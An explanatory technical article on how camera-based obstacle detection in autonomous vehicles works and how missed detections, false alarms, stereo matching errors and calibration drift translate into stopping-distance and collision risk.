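# Camera-based obstacle detection for autonomous vehicles: how perception errors become collision risk

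## What happens between the camera and the brakes

Camera-based obstacle detection uses video images to find objects in a car's path and estimate their distance, so that the car can slow down, stop or steer around them. Carmakers use it in automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes without the driver when a crash looks imminent, in systems that steer and keep their distance from other vehicles while a driver watches, and in driverless taxis. The detector can miss a real obstacle or report one that isn't there. Either mistake can lead to a crash, though usually neither does, and much depends on how the rest of the car uses the detector's output.

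Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h on a motorway and a wooden box, half a metre wide, lies in its lane. *The Safety Impact of Road Debris* (2025), from the AAA Foundation, a US road-safety research charity, estimates that about 53,000 police-reported crashes a year in the United States involve debris. In about 24,000 of them, a vehicle hit something that had already come to rest on the road. The researchers read 901 crash reports from Michigan, calculated what share of the possible debris crashes really involved debris, and applied that share to national data, so the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 20,000 to 29,000. The most common objects they could identify were vehicle parts, mostly tyres, followed by cargo such as mattresses and sofas.

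### From pixels to brake pressure

Most automated vehicles work on the principle "perceive, plan, act", according to *MTBF Model for AVs*, a 2022 paper by Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues at Intel and the driver-assistance company Mobileye. Splitting perception into image, detection and track gives five stages, with decision and braking as the last two.

The camera takes an image, say 20 times a second, and passes on a grid of brightness and colour values that doesn't identify any objects. If the camera spreads a 60-degree view across 2,000 pixels, a half-metre box 62 m away is about 14 pixels wide. Glare, fog or a dirty lens can obscure those pixels, leaving later stages little information for detecting the box.

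Next, a detector turns the pixels into a list of detected objects. The detector is usually a neural network, a program that has learned from many example images what obstacles look like. Each entry in the list gives a position, often a type of object, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a distance. The software gets the distance by comparing the views of two cameras or by estimating it from one. The entry for the box might be "unknown object, own lane, 75 m, score 0.6". A frame is one image, or one synchronised set of images, together with this output.

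A tracking program then compares the new list with those from earlier frames and joins entries that seem to belong to the same object into a track, a running record of that object. The track adds the object's speed, which a single frame lacks. If the gap to the box shrinks by 27.8 m every second, the car's own speed, the box is standing still. Tracking also smooths over brief errors. A shadow that the detector mistakes for an obstacle in one frame usually leaves no lasting track, and a real box that the detector misses for one frame stays on record for a moment. The program then passes on a statement such as "stationary object, own lane, 70 m, present in the last five frames".

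The planning software uses the track and the car's speed and intended path to check whether the object lies on that path and how much time is left. At a distance of 70 m and a closing speed of 27.8 m/s, the time to collision (distance divided by closing speed) is 2.5 seconds. The software then either issues a braking demand or does not. Systems differ greatly in how early they issue one. Tesla's owner's manual page *Collision Avoidance Assist* describes an AEB that acts once it calculates that a collision is unavoidable, to reduce the speed of impact. It releases the brakes if the driver steers sharply or accelerates hard, and also if it no longer detects the vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian ahead. Losing an obstacle from the detector's output can therefore cause harm even after braking has begun.

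The brakes receive only the braking demand, a single number computed from several million pixel values. They respond to that number in the same way whether or not there is a box in the lane.

### Missed detections, false alarms and wrong distances

A missed detection, or false negative, is a real obstacle that the system does not report. A false alarm, or false positive, is an obstacle that the system reports when none is there. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) calls this a "ghost obstacle". When a false alarm makes the car brake unnecessarily, the press calls it phantom braking.

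A distance error occurs when the system detects a real obstacle but misjudges how far away it is. The effect depends on the direction of the error. Suppose a car needs 62 m to stop. If a box is 55 m away and the system puts it at 75 m, the planner calculates that the car has room to stop and holds its speed, much as if the detector had missed the box. If the box is 90 m away and the system puts it at 50 m, the car brakes hard too early, much as it would for a false alarm. Oboril and colleagues separate errors that make a situation look safer than it is from those that make it look more dangerous, and they treat errors in measured speed the same way.

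A detector's test results depend on how close the tester requires a report to be to a real object to count as a match. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) points out that a single large position error can count as both a missed detection and a false alarm. If a box is at 55 m and the detector reports it at 75 m, too far away to match, the box is recorded as missed and the report as an obstacle that does not exist.

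Many perception errors, such as a false alarm two lanes away or a missed detection of a parked car behind a barrier, have no effect on the car's motion. Oboril and colleagues therefore call an error safety-relevant only if it changes the planner's decision, so that the car makes an unnecessary emergency manoeuvre or fails to make a necessary one.

How long an error lasts also matters. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines a scene from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded city drives, in which the detector missed a vehicle ahead in the same lane for 38 frames. Avoiding the vehicle by braking alone would have required a deceleration of at least 10 m/s², more than most cars can manage, but a gentle lane change would have been enough. In the same scene, a false alarm lasted 24 frames. Responding to it required only mild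 braking of about 1.5 m/s² in each frame, but a car that braked throughout would have lost 17.5 m/s (63 km/h). If each frame had been evaluated separately, the false alarm would have been rated as minor.

### Precision, recall and the threshold

Recall and precision measure how often a detector errs. Recall is the share of real obstacles that the detector reports, and precision is the share of its reports that correspond to real obstacles.

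Suppose a test drive contains 100 obstacles. The detector reports 95 objects, 90 of which are real. Its recall is 90/100, or 90%, and its precision is 90/95, or about 95%. Engineers choose the score below which the software discards a detection, and both figures depend on that choice. The numbers below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Score threshold | Obstacles found | Missed detections | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
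|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 75 | 25 | 1 | 75% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 5 | 90% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 97 | 3 | 40 | 97% | 71% |

The trade-off arises because the scores of real and false obstacles overlap. A brown box on wet asphalt might score 0.4, and the shadow of a bridge 0.45. Any threshold low enough to keep the box also keeps the shadow, so moving the threshold only exchanges one error for the other. To reduce both, engineers have to separate the scores with sharper images, better training or information from another source.

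Neither ratio translates directly into crashes. Recall usually gives the same weight to an obstacle in the next street as to one in the lane, and a detector that misses the box at 150 m may find it at 120 m, in plenty of time, so a recall of 90% does not mean the car would hit every tenth box. However, whatever hides the box in one frame, such as poor contrast, will probably hide it in the next, so 20 frames a second do not give the detector 20 independent chances. The detector in Oboril and colleagues' worked example had a recall of around 90%. It was an academic system working from laser measurements, and they expected a production vehicle with several kinds of sensor to do considerably better.

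A detector's precision can look better on a test set than on the road, because a test set contains many obstacles and a motorway lane is nearly always free of boxes. At 20 frames a second, a car processes 72,000 frames an hour. A false alarm in only one frame in 10,000 would produce about seven false alarms an hour, while a driver may go years without meeting a box in the lane. If the car braked hard for every single-frame detection, nearly all its emergency stops would be unnecessary. This is a large part of why planners wait for a track, and why engineers cannot set the detection threshold very low and accept the false alarms.

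### The distance at which the box must be confirmed

Waiting uses up road. The distance a car needs in order to stop is

stopping distance = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed in metres per second, t is the delay between confirming the obstacle and full braking, and a is the deceleration. The first term is the distance the car covers at full speed during the delay. The second is the braking distance: slowing from v to zero takes v/a seconds, and the average speed over that time is v/2.

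Oboril and colleagues use a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 8 m/s² to illustrate hard braking behind a stationary vehicle. At 100 km/h (27.8 m/s), the car travels 13.9 m during the delay and 48.2 m while braking, a total of 62 m. On a wet road, where the tyres may give only 5 m/s², the braking distance grows to 77.2 m and the total to 91 m.

The system has to confirm the box in time for the car to stop short of it, and the detector has to pick it out before that. If the tracker needs another quarter of a second of frames to confirm an object, the car travels a further 7 m, and the detector has to pick out the box at about 69 m on a dry road and 98 m on a wet one. Every additional tenth of a second adds 2.8 m to these distances.

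Speed affects stopping distance more than delay does, because the braking term depends on the square of speed. At 130 km/h the same formula gives a stopping distance of 100 m on a dry road and 148 m on a wet one. Tesla states that the cameras and sensors behind its forward collision warning monitor up to about 160 m of the driving path. That is 12 m more than the wet-road stopping distance, and a car at 130 km/h covers 12 m in a third of a second. Rain lengthens the stopping distance and is also among the conditions that Tesla lists as degrading its cameras.

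A vehicle can also swerve to avoid a box, but swerving has its own risks. The AAA Foundation estimates that crashes following an attempt to avoid debris made up about 11% of all debris crashes but 49% of debris-crash deaths.

### Who is meant to catch the error

In a driver-assistance system, a person remains responsible and is supposed to correct the system's errors, but a driverless vehicle has no one to do this. A missed detection therefore has very different consequences in the two, even though their cameras and software may be much the same.

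Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a driver-assistance system. On the owner's manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, Tesla tells drivers to stay attentive and be ready to take over at all times. Tesla also warns that several factors, including road debris, can affect automatic emergency braking (AEB) and cause "no braking or inappropriate or untimely braking".

Electrek's *Watch Tesla FSD v14 Lite drive over a giant log without stopping* describes a dashcam video of an August 2026 incident. A car with the supervised system switched on was driving at 32 mph (51 km/h) on a wet, foggy road when it ran over a log lying across the lane. The car did not slow down, and the driver did not intervene. With the wet-road values above, a car at that speed needs about 28 m to stop. The video doesn't show whether the detector missed the log, the tracker discarded it, or the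 planner received it and did not act. The owner said that he should have been paying attention and that the car should have stopped.

A supervising driver who takes 1.5 seconds to notice a problem and brake needs 90 m to stop from 100 km/h on a dry road, while the system needs 62 m. A driver who waits until 62 m to see whether the car will brake for the box therefore cannot stop in time, so supervision works only if the driver acts before the system has clearly failed.

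The division of labour between driver and car also affects where engineers can sensibly set the detection threshold. An emergency brake that backs up an attentive driver can hold off in doubtful cases, because the driver should already be braking and false alarms are a nuisance or worse. A driverless car that doesn't brake in a doubtful case will hit the obstacle if the obstacle is real. It therefore needs higher recall, but it also needs fewer false alarms than a low threshold would produce, because no one on board can cancel an unnecessary stop.

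At the end of 2026, Tesla is the most prominent company relying mainly on cameras. Its *Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability* describes Model 3, Model Y and Cybertruck vehicles that have no radar and depend on cameras and neural networks. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that Tesla announced in September that its driverless taxi fleet, Robotaxi, had passed one million miles without a safety monitor in the car. *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'* (Digital Journal, 2026) reports that the Cybercab is in service in some US cities. The car has no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger cannot take over.

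Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, uses radar and lidar as well as cameras. Radar measures the distance and speed of objects from the echoes of radio waves. Lidar uses laser light instead and builds a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings. Waymo (2024) lists 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars on its sixth-generation system. The company's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, disputes that cameras alone are enough, according to TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems*. By February 2026 the company had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo (2026). In October it was still covering about seven times as many miles a week as Tesla's Robotaxi, according to Lambert's *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (2026).

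## How two cameras measure distance and find obstacles

A stereo pair is two cameras that view the same scene at the same moment from slightly different positions. The closer an object is, the more it shifts between the left and right images, so software can calculate a point's distance from the size of its shift. The main advantage for detecting obstacles such as a wooden box or a lost exhaust pipe is that the software doesn't have to recognise them first, since they may look unlike anything in a detector's training images. However, accuracy falls steeply with distance, and the cameras have to stay aligned to within a few hundredths of a degree.

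### Distance from disparity

Suppose two identical cameras face straight ahead, side by side, with a baseline of B metres between them. A point lies Z metres ahead of the left camera and X metres to its right, so X and Z form two sides of a right-angled triangle. Behind the lens there is a small triangle of the same shape. Its sides are the focal length f and the distance x from the image centre to the spot where the point appears. Triangles of the same shape have sides in the same proportion, so x/f = X/Z. With f in pixels, x comes out in pixels too:

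x_left = f·X/Z

The right camera sits B metres further to the right, so for that camera the point is only X − B metres to the side:

x_right = f·(X − B)/Z

Subtracting one from the other removes X, which nobody knows in advance, and leaves the disparity d = fB/Z. Solving for the distance gives

Z = fB/d

In *Lost and Found* (2016), Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues tested obstacle detection at the carmaker Daimler using two cameras 0.21 m apart, each with a focal length of 2,300 pixels. The focal length times the distance between the cameras, fB, is 483 pixel-metres. A car needs about 62 m to stop from 100 km/h on a dry road, and a box at that distance has a disparity of 483/62, or 7.8 pixels.

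Differentiating Z = fB/d shows how a small mistake in the disparity carries over to the distance:

distance error ≈ Z²/(fB) × disparity error

Twice the distance means four times the error. For the Daimler rig the figures are:

| True distance | Disparity | Distance error from 0.25 px | Measured distance if the disparity is 1 px too small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 24.2 px | 0.2 m | 20.9 m |
| 62 m | 7.8 px | 2 m | 71 m |
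| 100 m | 4.8 px | 5 m | 126 m |

The rule holds only for small errors. For an obstacle 100 m away, a disparity one pixel too small gives a distance of 126 m, while one pixel too large gives 83 m. The same pixel error therefore causes a larger distance error when it makes the obstacle look further away than it is.

A random distance error of 2 m at 62 m does little harm by itself, since a car at 100 km/h covers 2 m in 0.07 seconds, but it makes the object's speed hard to estimate. If the tracker calculates speed from two measurements a quarter of a second apart, each with that error, the result is typically wrong by about 11 m/s (41 km/h). To tell a stationary box from a slow lorry at that range, the software has to combine many frames or use other cues, such as how fast the object grows in the image.

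Engineers can reduce the error by increasing f or B. A longer focal length narrows the view, and the Daimler cameras already covered only about 48 degrees. A wider baseline is harder to keep rigid, though trucks have room for one. *Object-Centric Stereo Ranging for Autonomous Driving* (Huang, 2026) gives the example of a truck with a 0.30 m baseline and a focal length of 2,000 pixels. A vehicle 200 m ahead has a disparity of 3 pixels, and a quarter-pixel error changes the estimated distance by about 17 m. *Depth and Image Fusion for Road Obstacle Detection Using Stereo Camera* (Perezyabov, Gavrilenkov and Afanasyev, 2025) used off-the-shelf stereo cameras with baselines of about 15 cm or less, and their range ended at 10 to 15 m.

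### Matching the two images

For each pixel in the left image, the software must find the pixel in the right image that shows the same point, which is harder than the geometry. *Computer Stereo Vision for Autonomous Driving* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual sequence of steps.

The first step is rectification. Real cameras never point in exactly the same direction, and their lenses bend straight lines. The software corrects the lens distortion and then resamples both images as if two perfectly parallel cameras had taken them. A point in row 400 of the left image then also lies in row 400 of the right image, so the software can search for it in a single row instead of the whole image. Rectification requires the calibration, a stored record of each camera's optics and of the exact angle and offset between the two.

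The software then calculates a matching cost, a number that measures how poorly a patch in the left image fits a patch in the right image at a given disparity. The simplest cost adds up the differences in brightness, but it is unreliable when one camera exposes longer than the other. The census transform avoids this by recording only whether each neighbouring pixel is brighter than the central one. Huang does this in a 5 × 5 window and stores the results as a string of ones and zeros. If the right image is 20% brighter throughout, the string stays the same because the pixels keep their order of brightness. The cost is the number of positions at which the left and right strings differ.

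One pixel's costs often have several minima that are nearly as low as each other, so picking the lowest for each pixel separately gives a speckled map. Semi-global matching, which Heiko Hirschmüller published in 2005, adds the assumption that neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same surface. It looks for the disparity map D with the lowest value of

E(D) = Σ_p [ C(p, D_p) + Σ_q P₁·(1 if |D_p − D_q| = 1) + Σ_q P₂·(1 if |D_p − D_q| > 1) ]

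Here p runs over all pixels, q over the neighbours of p, and C is the matching cost. The formula adds a small penalty P₁ when two neighbours differ by one pixel of disparity, as they do on a sloping surface like the road, and a larger penalty P₂ when they differ by more, as at the edge of a car. Because finding the exact minimum for a whole image would take too long, the algorithm works along straight lines through the image in several directions. At each pixel, it adds the matching cost of each possible disparity to the lowest total, including penalties, carried over from the previous pixel. It then sums the results from all directions and picks the disparity with the lowest total for each pixel.

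The penalties reduce mismatches in the disparity map, but they can also erase small obstacles. Suppose, with invented but reasonable numbers, that a stone covers four pixels of a row. Its correct disparity adds 5 per pixel to the total that the algorithm minimizes, and the disparity of the road behind it adds 30, so the correct choice lowers the total by 100. But the disparity has to jump at both edges of the stone, and with P₂ = 60 the two jumps add 120. The solution with the lowest total along that row therefore gives the stone the distance of the road, and the stone disappears. For a stone ten pixels wide, the correct disparity would lower the total by 250, so the stone would survive. Lowering P₂ keeps more stones but also more random mismatches, which later steps may treat as obstacles.

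So far the disparities are whole numbers, which is far too coarse at long range. For the Daimler rig, 8 pixels means 60 m and 7 pixels means 69 m, with nothing in between. The software therefore fits a parabola through the best cost S₀ and the costs on either side, S₋ and S₊, and takes its lowest point:

d = d₀ − (S₊ − S₋) / (2·(S₊ + S₋ − 2S₀))

If the costs at 7, 8 and 9 pixels are 14, 6 and 10, the formula gives 8.17 pixels, or 59.1 m.

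Finally, the software repeats the search from the right image to the left and discards any pixel for which this second search doesn't lead back to roughly the starting point. Fan and colleagues note that this left-right check removes most of the areas that only one camera can see. The check leaves holes in the map, which a median filter can fill with nearby values, but if an obstacle was in the hole, the filter may well replace it with road.

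### From a disparity map to obstacles

A disparity map gives a distance for most pixels but doesn't show which of them belong to obstacles. Software can separate obstacles from the road because the road lies flat and obstacles stand upright. Disparity increases down a patch of road, because lower image rows show nearer road, but stays the same from top to bottom of an upright surface.

The same triangles determine how clearly an obstacle stands out from the road. If the cameras are h metres above the road and the object is H metres high, the disparity at its top edge exceeds that of the road behind it, in the same image row, by d·H/h. With cameras 1.2 m up, a 5 cm object stands out by 1 pixel at 20 m but by only a third of a pixel at 62 m, barely more than the quarter-pixel error assumed above. A box half a metre high would stand out by about 3 pixels at 62 m, so stereo vision has a fair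 chance of finding it at the distance where a car on a dry motorway needs to detect it.

The most direct method is to fit a road surface and mark everything that rises above it. Perezyabov and colleagues fit a flat plane to the points and group whatever lies above it into clusters. Smagina, Shepelev and colleagues (2018), in *Obstacle Detection Quality as a Problem-Oriented Approach to Stereo Vision Algorithms Estimation*, removed all points below an adjustable height, projected the rest onto the road plane and treated each connected patch as an object. Working on a self-driving bus, they scored each frame by whether the bus would have stopped correctly for something within 7 m. With an expert's settings, the system made 67.7% of the necessary stops and no false ones. Tuning both the matcher and the detector raised this to 82.2%, but the rate of false stops rose to 1.1%. If that rate applied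 to every empty frame, a bus that reacted to single frames would stop unnecessarily about twice a minute at the three frames a second they recorded.

This method depends on an accurate road model. If the software gets the slope of the road wrong by half a degree, its estimate of the road surface at 62 m is 54 cm too high, which hides the box, or 54 cm too low, which makes bare asphalt look like an obstacle. A flat plane can easily be that wrong on a crest or in a dip. Engineers have therefore replaced it with several connected planes or smooth curves, and some have tried to do without a road model.

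Stixels are among the methods that use a road model, in this case a curved one estimated beforehand. The algorithm divides the image into narrow vertical strips and finds the best way to split each strip into road and upright segments, each with a single distance. It assumes, among other things, that objects normally stand on the ground. The output is a few hundred rectangles instead of two million pixels, and it suits cars, walls and pedestrians well.

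Point clustering works without a road model. The software places an imaginary cone, opening upwards, on each measured point. A second point inside the cone lies steeply above the first, so the software links the two as parts of an obstacle. The method still works on hills because it uses only the points' positions relative to one another. However, noise can cause false detections, since a few badly measured road points can fall inside one another's cones.

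Pinggera and colleagues tested the two explanations, road or obstacle, directly on the images. For each small patch, their software fits two surfaces, one within 25 degrees of flat road and one within 45 degrees of upright. It tilts and shifts each surface until the patch's predicted appearance in the other image matches that image as closely as possible. If the upright surface fits better by more than a set margin, the patch counts as an obstacle. The disparity map is only a starting point, so its errors affect the result less. The fast version of the method takes about 50 milliseconds per image on a graphics processor, compared with 500 for the original. In a last step, the software groups the obstacle points and cuts the groups into strips like Stixels.

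### The Lost and Found test

To compare these methods, the Daimler team put 37 types of object on roads, including pallets, tyres, a football and a toy car, and recorded 112 stereo sequences in 13 places. They labelled the obstacles pixel by pixel in every tenth frame, 2,104 in all. The test set had more difficult road profiles than the training set and included nine objects that didn't appear in it.

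The direct test detected objects as low as 5 cm at a distance of 20 m. With the 0.5-second delay and 8 m/s² braking used earlier, a car can stop within 20 m from about 52 km/h, so this range is useful in towns but much too short for motorways.

The team also measured how much of each object the strips covered, weighting all objects equally regardless of size. The direct methods covered about 40% on average and produced three false strips per frame. The share of objects found may be higher than 40%, because a strip over part of a tyre may be enough to locate it. At 20 frames a second, three false strips per frame is 60 a second, which a tracker would have to filter out.

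Stixels did worst on the test part. Where the road had an awkward shape, the road model failed, and the algorithm marked so much ordinary road as obstacle that its results fell outside the published graph. In one scene, where the road had a double kink, only the direct test found a tyre. All the methods missed a square timber in the same scene because it was too low. The team used no colour or learned detector, so its results show what geometry alone could do in 2016. The obstacles the methods missed were small, low or far away, as the d·H/h rule would suggest.

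### Measuring only the objects already found

Huang's 2026 report describes another way to measure long distances. A neural network first finds vehicles in the left image, and the software then matches only the pixels inside each detected outline. It assigns each distant object a single disparity, based on perhaps 100 to 500 matched points. Averaging 400 points would cut a quarter-pixel error to about a hundredth of a pixel if their errors were independent, but neighbouring points share the same blur and misalignment, so the real gain must be smaller. The report rates the method's long-range accuracy as high but gives no measured distance errors to support that rating.

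Huang argues that stereo has a safety advantage because it can measure an obstacle without recognising it. In this design, though, the software doesn't outline or measure the distance to an object that the network fails to detect, so stereo keeps that advantage only if the system also computes a full disparity map. The software also discards a stereo distance that differs too much from an estimate based on the object's apparent size and position on the road. This is a sensible safeguard against mismatches when the object is a car, but for an odd-shaped piece of cargo the estimate may be wrong and the discarded distance correct.

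### What learned matchers have changed

Since the Daimler test, neural networks have largely replaced hand-written matching costs in research. A learned matcher turns each image into a grid of numerical features, compares the features at every candidate disparity and then refines its answer in several passes. It learns to do this from image pairs with known disparities, most of them computer-rendered. Learned matchers used to do well only on the kind of images they had trained on. Researchers now check for this weakness with "zero-shot" tests, which use datasets the network has never trained on. For driving, the usual dataset is KITTI 2015, which contains real street scenes with distances measured by lidar. A pixel counts as wrong if its disparity is off by more than 3 pixels and by more than 5%.

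At the chipmaker NVIDIA, Wen, Trepte and colleagues (2025) trained a network called FoundationStereo on a million rendered image pairs and gave it features from Depth Anything V2, a network that estimates depth from a single image. FoundationStereo got 2.8% of pixels wrong on KITTI without training on that dataset. RAFT-Stereo, a widely used matcher from 2021, got 5.5% wrong after training on a smaller rendered collection, and the best competitor with broader training got 4.5% wrong. However, FoundationStereo was slow. It took 0.7 seconds per image pair, and a car at 100 km/h travels 19 m in that time.

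Wen, Dewan and Birchfield (2025), in *Fast-FoundationStereo*, removed most of that delay. They trained a smaller network to imitate the large one, searched automatically for faster components and added 1.4 million real image pairs from the internet, which the large network had labelled. Their comparison, all on the same desktop graphics card, includes Booster, a collection of shiny and transparent objects that older matchers handle badly:

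| Matcher | Time per image pair | Wrong pixels, KITTI 2015 | Wrong pixels (over 2 px), Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoundationStereo | 496 ms | 2.80% | 5.18% |
| Fast-FoundationStereo | 49 ms | 3.25% | 6.61% |
| RT-IGEV, same training data | 45 ms | 4.00% | 18.19% |
| RT-IGEV, small rendered collection only | 45 ms | 6.00% | 23.09% |

Optimised software cuts the time from 49 milliseconds to 21. These times are a lower limit for a vehicle, because the team timed the matchers on images considerably smaller than those from the Daimler cameras, and a car's computer also runs other tasks.

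*PromptStereo* (2026) reports better results than FoundationStereo and a lead of more than 50% over the next-best matcher on Booster. *STEREOFLOW* (2026) reports a fifth fewer errors on KITTI 2015 than DEFOM-Stereo, which had an error rate of 4.9%. *WAVE-Stereo* (2026) describes a matcher that takes 66 milliseconds and uses no single-image depth network. In *TRUST-Stereo*, Sohrabipour, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe a matcher that takes about 50 milliseconds and has an error rate of 3.49% on KITTI 2015, or 1.64% after further training on KITTI images. Small differences between papers mean little because the teams trained on different data, but the drop from 3.49% to 1.64% is large enough to suggest that training on images from the car's own cameras still helps.

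These percentages don't directly measure how many obstacles a matcher finds. A box half a metre across at 62 m covers about 340 of the two million pixels in one of the Daimler images, or 0.016%. A matcher with 2.8% wrong pixels could get all 340 wrong with no visible effect on its score. The 3-pixel tolerance also allows large distance errors at long range. On the Daimler rig, a box at 62 m that the matcher placed at 98 m would still count as correct.

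Sohrabipour and colleagues describe why fast matchers tend to miss small objects. To save time, these programs first match much smaller versions of the images, then search only a narrow range around that first estimate at higher resolution. At one sixteenth of full size, a box 18 pixels wide shrinks to about one pixel. If the first estimate gives the disparity of the road behind the box, the box's correct disparity may lie outside the range that the later steps search, and they can't recover it. The network's confidence score can be high even when the match is wrong. The researchers add a module that estimates how far off the first estimate is and moves the search range accordingly.

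Knowledge learned from single images lets a stereo matcher assign a sensible distance to a blank wall or a glass door, where an older matcher would leave a gap. But where the two images contain no usable match, the distance comes from what similar scenes looked like in training, so stereo loses some of its independence from recognition. If that distance is plausible but wrong, the planner gets no warning, whereas a gap would have shown that the distance was unknown.

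### Failures, by the error they cause

Stereo cameras miss obstacles mostly because the two images have nothing distinctive to match. On a plain grey box or the side of a white lorry, every disparity fits about equally well except at the edges. Savino, Piantini and colleagues (2017), in *Obstacle Detection Tests in Real-World Traffic Contexts*, mounted stereo cameras on a scooter and found gaps in the disparity map wherever there was too little texture for semi-global matching. Perezyabov and colleagues found that disparity fluctuated on blank and mirror-like surfaces, which made small obstacles hard or impossible to detect.

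Stereo cannot measure the distance to an obstacle when something blocks one camera's view of it. Suppose a parked car stands 10 m ahead and a child steps out from behind it at 30 m. At the child's distance, a strip next to the car's edge is visible to only one camera. The strip is B·(30/10 − 1) wide, or 42 cm on the Daimler rig, which is roughly the width of the child. At first, stereo cannot measure the child's distance, and the car has to rely on a detector that uses one image.

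A blocked lens has the same effect over a larger area. If mud or a leaf covers part of the left lens, the right camera still has a clear view, but that part of the scene has no disparity. Glare on one side does the same. The second camera can't serve as a backup for measuring distance because a stereo measurement needs both, so a pair is more likely to lose the measurement than either camera is to fail alone.

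Repeating patterns produce false alarms as well as wrong distances. The posts of a railing look alike, so the matcher may pair a post in the left image with its neighbour in the right. If the posts are s metres apart, the measured distance becomes Z·B/(B + s) or Z·B/(B − s), depending on which neighbour it picks. With posts 10 cm apart at 40 m, the Daimler rig would measure the railing at 27 m or 76 m. On a bend, where the railing lies straight ahead, 27 m could be close enough to trigger braking. The left-right check catches the mistake only if the search back from the right image lands on a different post from the original one in the left image.

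Reflections can make an obstacle seem farther away or cause a false alarm. If the polished end of a tanker 40 m ahead reflects something 10 m in front of it, the tanker can appear to be 50 m away, because the matcher measures the distance to the mirror image. Tail lights reflected in a wet road also match well, but their points lie below the surface. If the road model bends down to include them, the real road beside them seems to rise, which may cause a false alarm. Vibration and motion blur also distort the measured road surface. Savino and colleagues found that the asphalt became noticeably noisier in the map once the scooter was moving. A noisy surface hides low objects, and its peaks can be mistaken for obstacles.

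### Calibration drift

Over months of use, vibration, temperature changes and mechanical stress move the two cameras slightly relative to each other, but the stored calibration stays the same. If one camera tilts up or down, the rows of the two images no longer line up and the matcher loses many matches, which is easy to notice. A sideways rotation is more dangerous because the images still match well even though every disparity is wrong by the same amount, about f times the angle in radians.

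A rotation of 0.01 degrees shifts each disparity on the Daimler rig by 2,300 × 0.000175, or 0.4 pixels. At 0.05 degrees the shift is 2 pixels. One edge of a camera housing 4 cm wide then needs to move by only 0.035 mm, about half the thickness of a human hair. If the shift makes the disparities too small, the measured distances are:

| True distance | After 0.01° of drift | After 0.05° of drift |
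|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 20.3 m | 21.8 m |
| 62 m | 65 m | 84 m |
| 100 m | 109 m | 171 m |

Suppose a car at 100 km/h brakes when the system puts a box at 62 m, the shortest distance in which it can stop. With 0.05 degrees of drift, the box is only 49 m away, and the car hits it at just over 50 km/h. Drift the other way makes everything look too close and causes early or unnecessary braking. Averaging over more pixels or frames doesn't help, because the error is the same in all of them.

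Software can try to correct the calibration while the car drives. Most recent methods look for points that appear in both images and adjust the alignment until their rows agree. This signal is weak for a sideways rotation, because 0.05 degrees moves a point near the corner of a Daimler image up or down by only about a fifth of a pixel. Distant hills and radar provide more direct checks. The hills should have a disparity of zero, so a reading of −2 pixels on the horizon shows drift. Huang's system compares stereo with radar and corrects the disparities by up to 3 pixels. *CalQNet* (2021) describes a network trained to recognise poor calibration from the images themselves, using pairs with deliberately disturbed calibration values.

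Aligned rows don't guarantee correct distances either. Peng, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Row Alignment*, point out that a correction can line up the rows but still stretch or crop the images in ways that harm the matching. It may also change the scale of the images, in which case the formula Z = fB/d must use the new focal length. Their method allows scale changes of up to about 8%, which would shift the estimated distance of a box at 62 m by 5 m if the formula used the old f. By correcting the images and the focal length together, they reduced the average distance error of three matchers by 30% to 41% compared with the best earlier method.

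That gain comes from simulated drives. On recordings from a real lorry, the researchers could measure only how well the rows lined up, which improved by 7%. *TESO* (2026) explains that most of this work relies on simulation because there were no real recordings in which the exact amount of drift was known. Its test data come from a driving simulator in which the right camera turns by 0.01 degrees per frame, far faster than a bracket on a car would normally bend.

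## How detection works without a stereo pair

Many cars detect obstacles with one forward camera, or with several cameras whose views overlap only at the edges. A single image contains no disparity, so a small nearby object can look exactly like a large distant one. The software has to estimate distance from other cues, such as the object's usual size, the point where it touches the road, its growth in the image as the car approaches, or patterns a neural network has learned from other images. Most such systems also have to recognise an obstacle before they can report it, and this can matter more than the loss of distance accuracy.

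### Distance from one camera

If the software knows an object's real height H and measures its height h in the image, the distance follows from similar triangles, as it does in stereo:

Z = fH/h

At the Daimler cameras' focal length of 2,300 pixels, a car 1.5 m tall appears 57.5 pixels tall at 60 m, and a one-pixel error changes the estimated distance by about 1 m. *Vision-based Vehicle Speed Estimation* (2021), a survey, points out that this error grows with the square of the distance even with perfect calibration. A wrong value for H, the object's height, does more harm because it shifts the estimated distance by the same percentage at every range. If the software mistakes a 1.1 m child for a 1.7 m adult, it puts the child at 31 m when the true distance is 20 m. The method doesn't work for a wooden box, which has no usual height.

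The point where an object touches the road gives the distance without any knowledge of its size. On a flat road, the further away that point is, the closer it lies to the horizon in the image:

Z = fY/y

Here Y is the height of the camera above the road, and y is the number of pixels between the horizon and the contact point. Suppose the camera is 1.4 m up and the object is 60 m away. The line of sight to the contact point then slopes down by 1.34°. If the camera points 0.2° higher than the software assumes, the slope seems to be 1.54° and the calculated distance is about 52 m. If it points 0.2° lower, the calculated distance is just over 70 m. A car at 100 km/h needs 62 m to stop, so in the second case the software would calculate that the car had 8 m to spare when it was already too close to stop in time.

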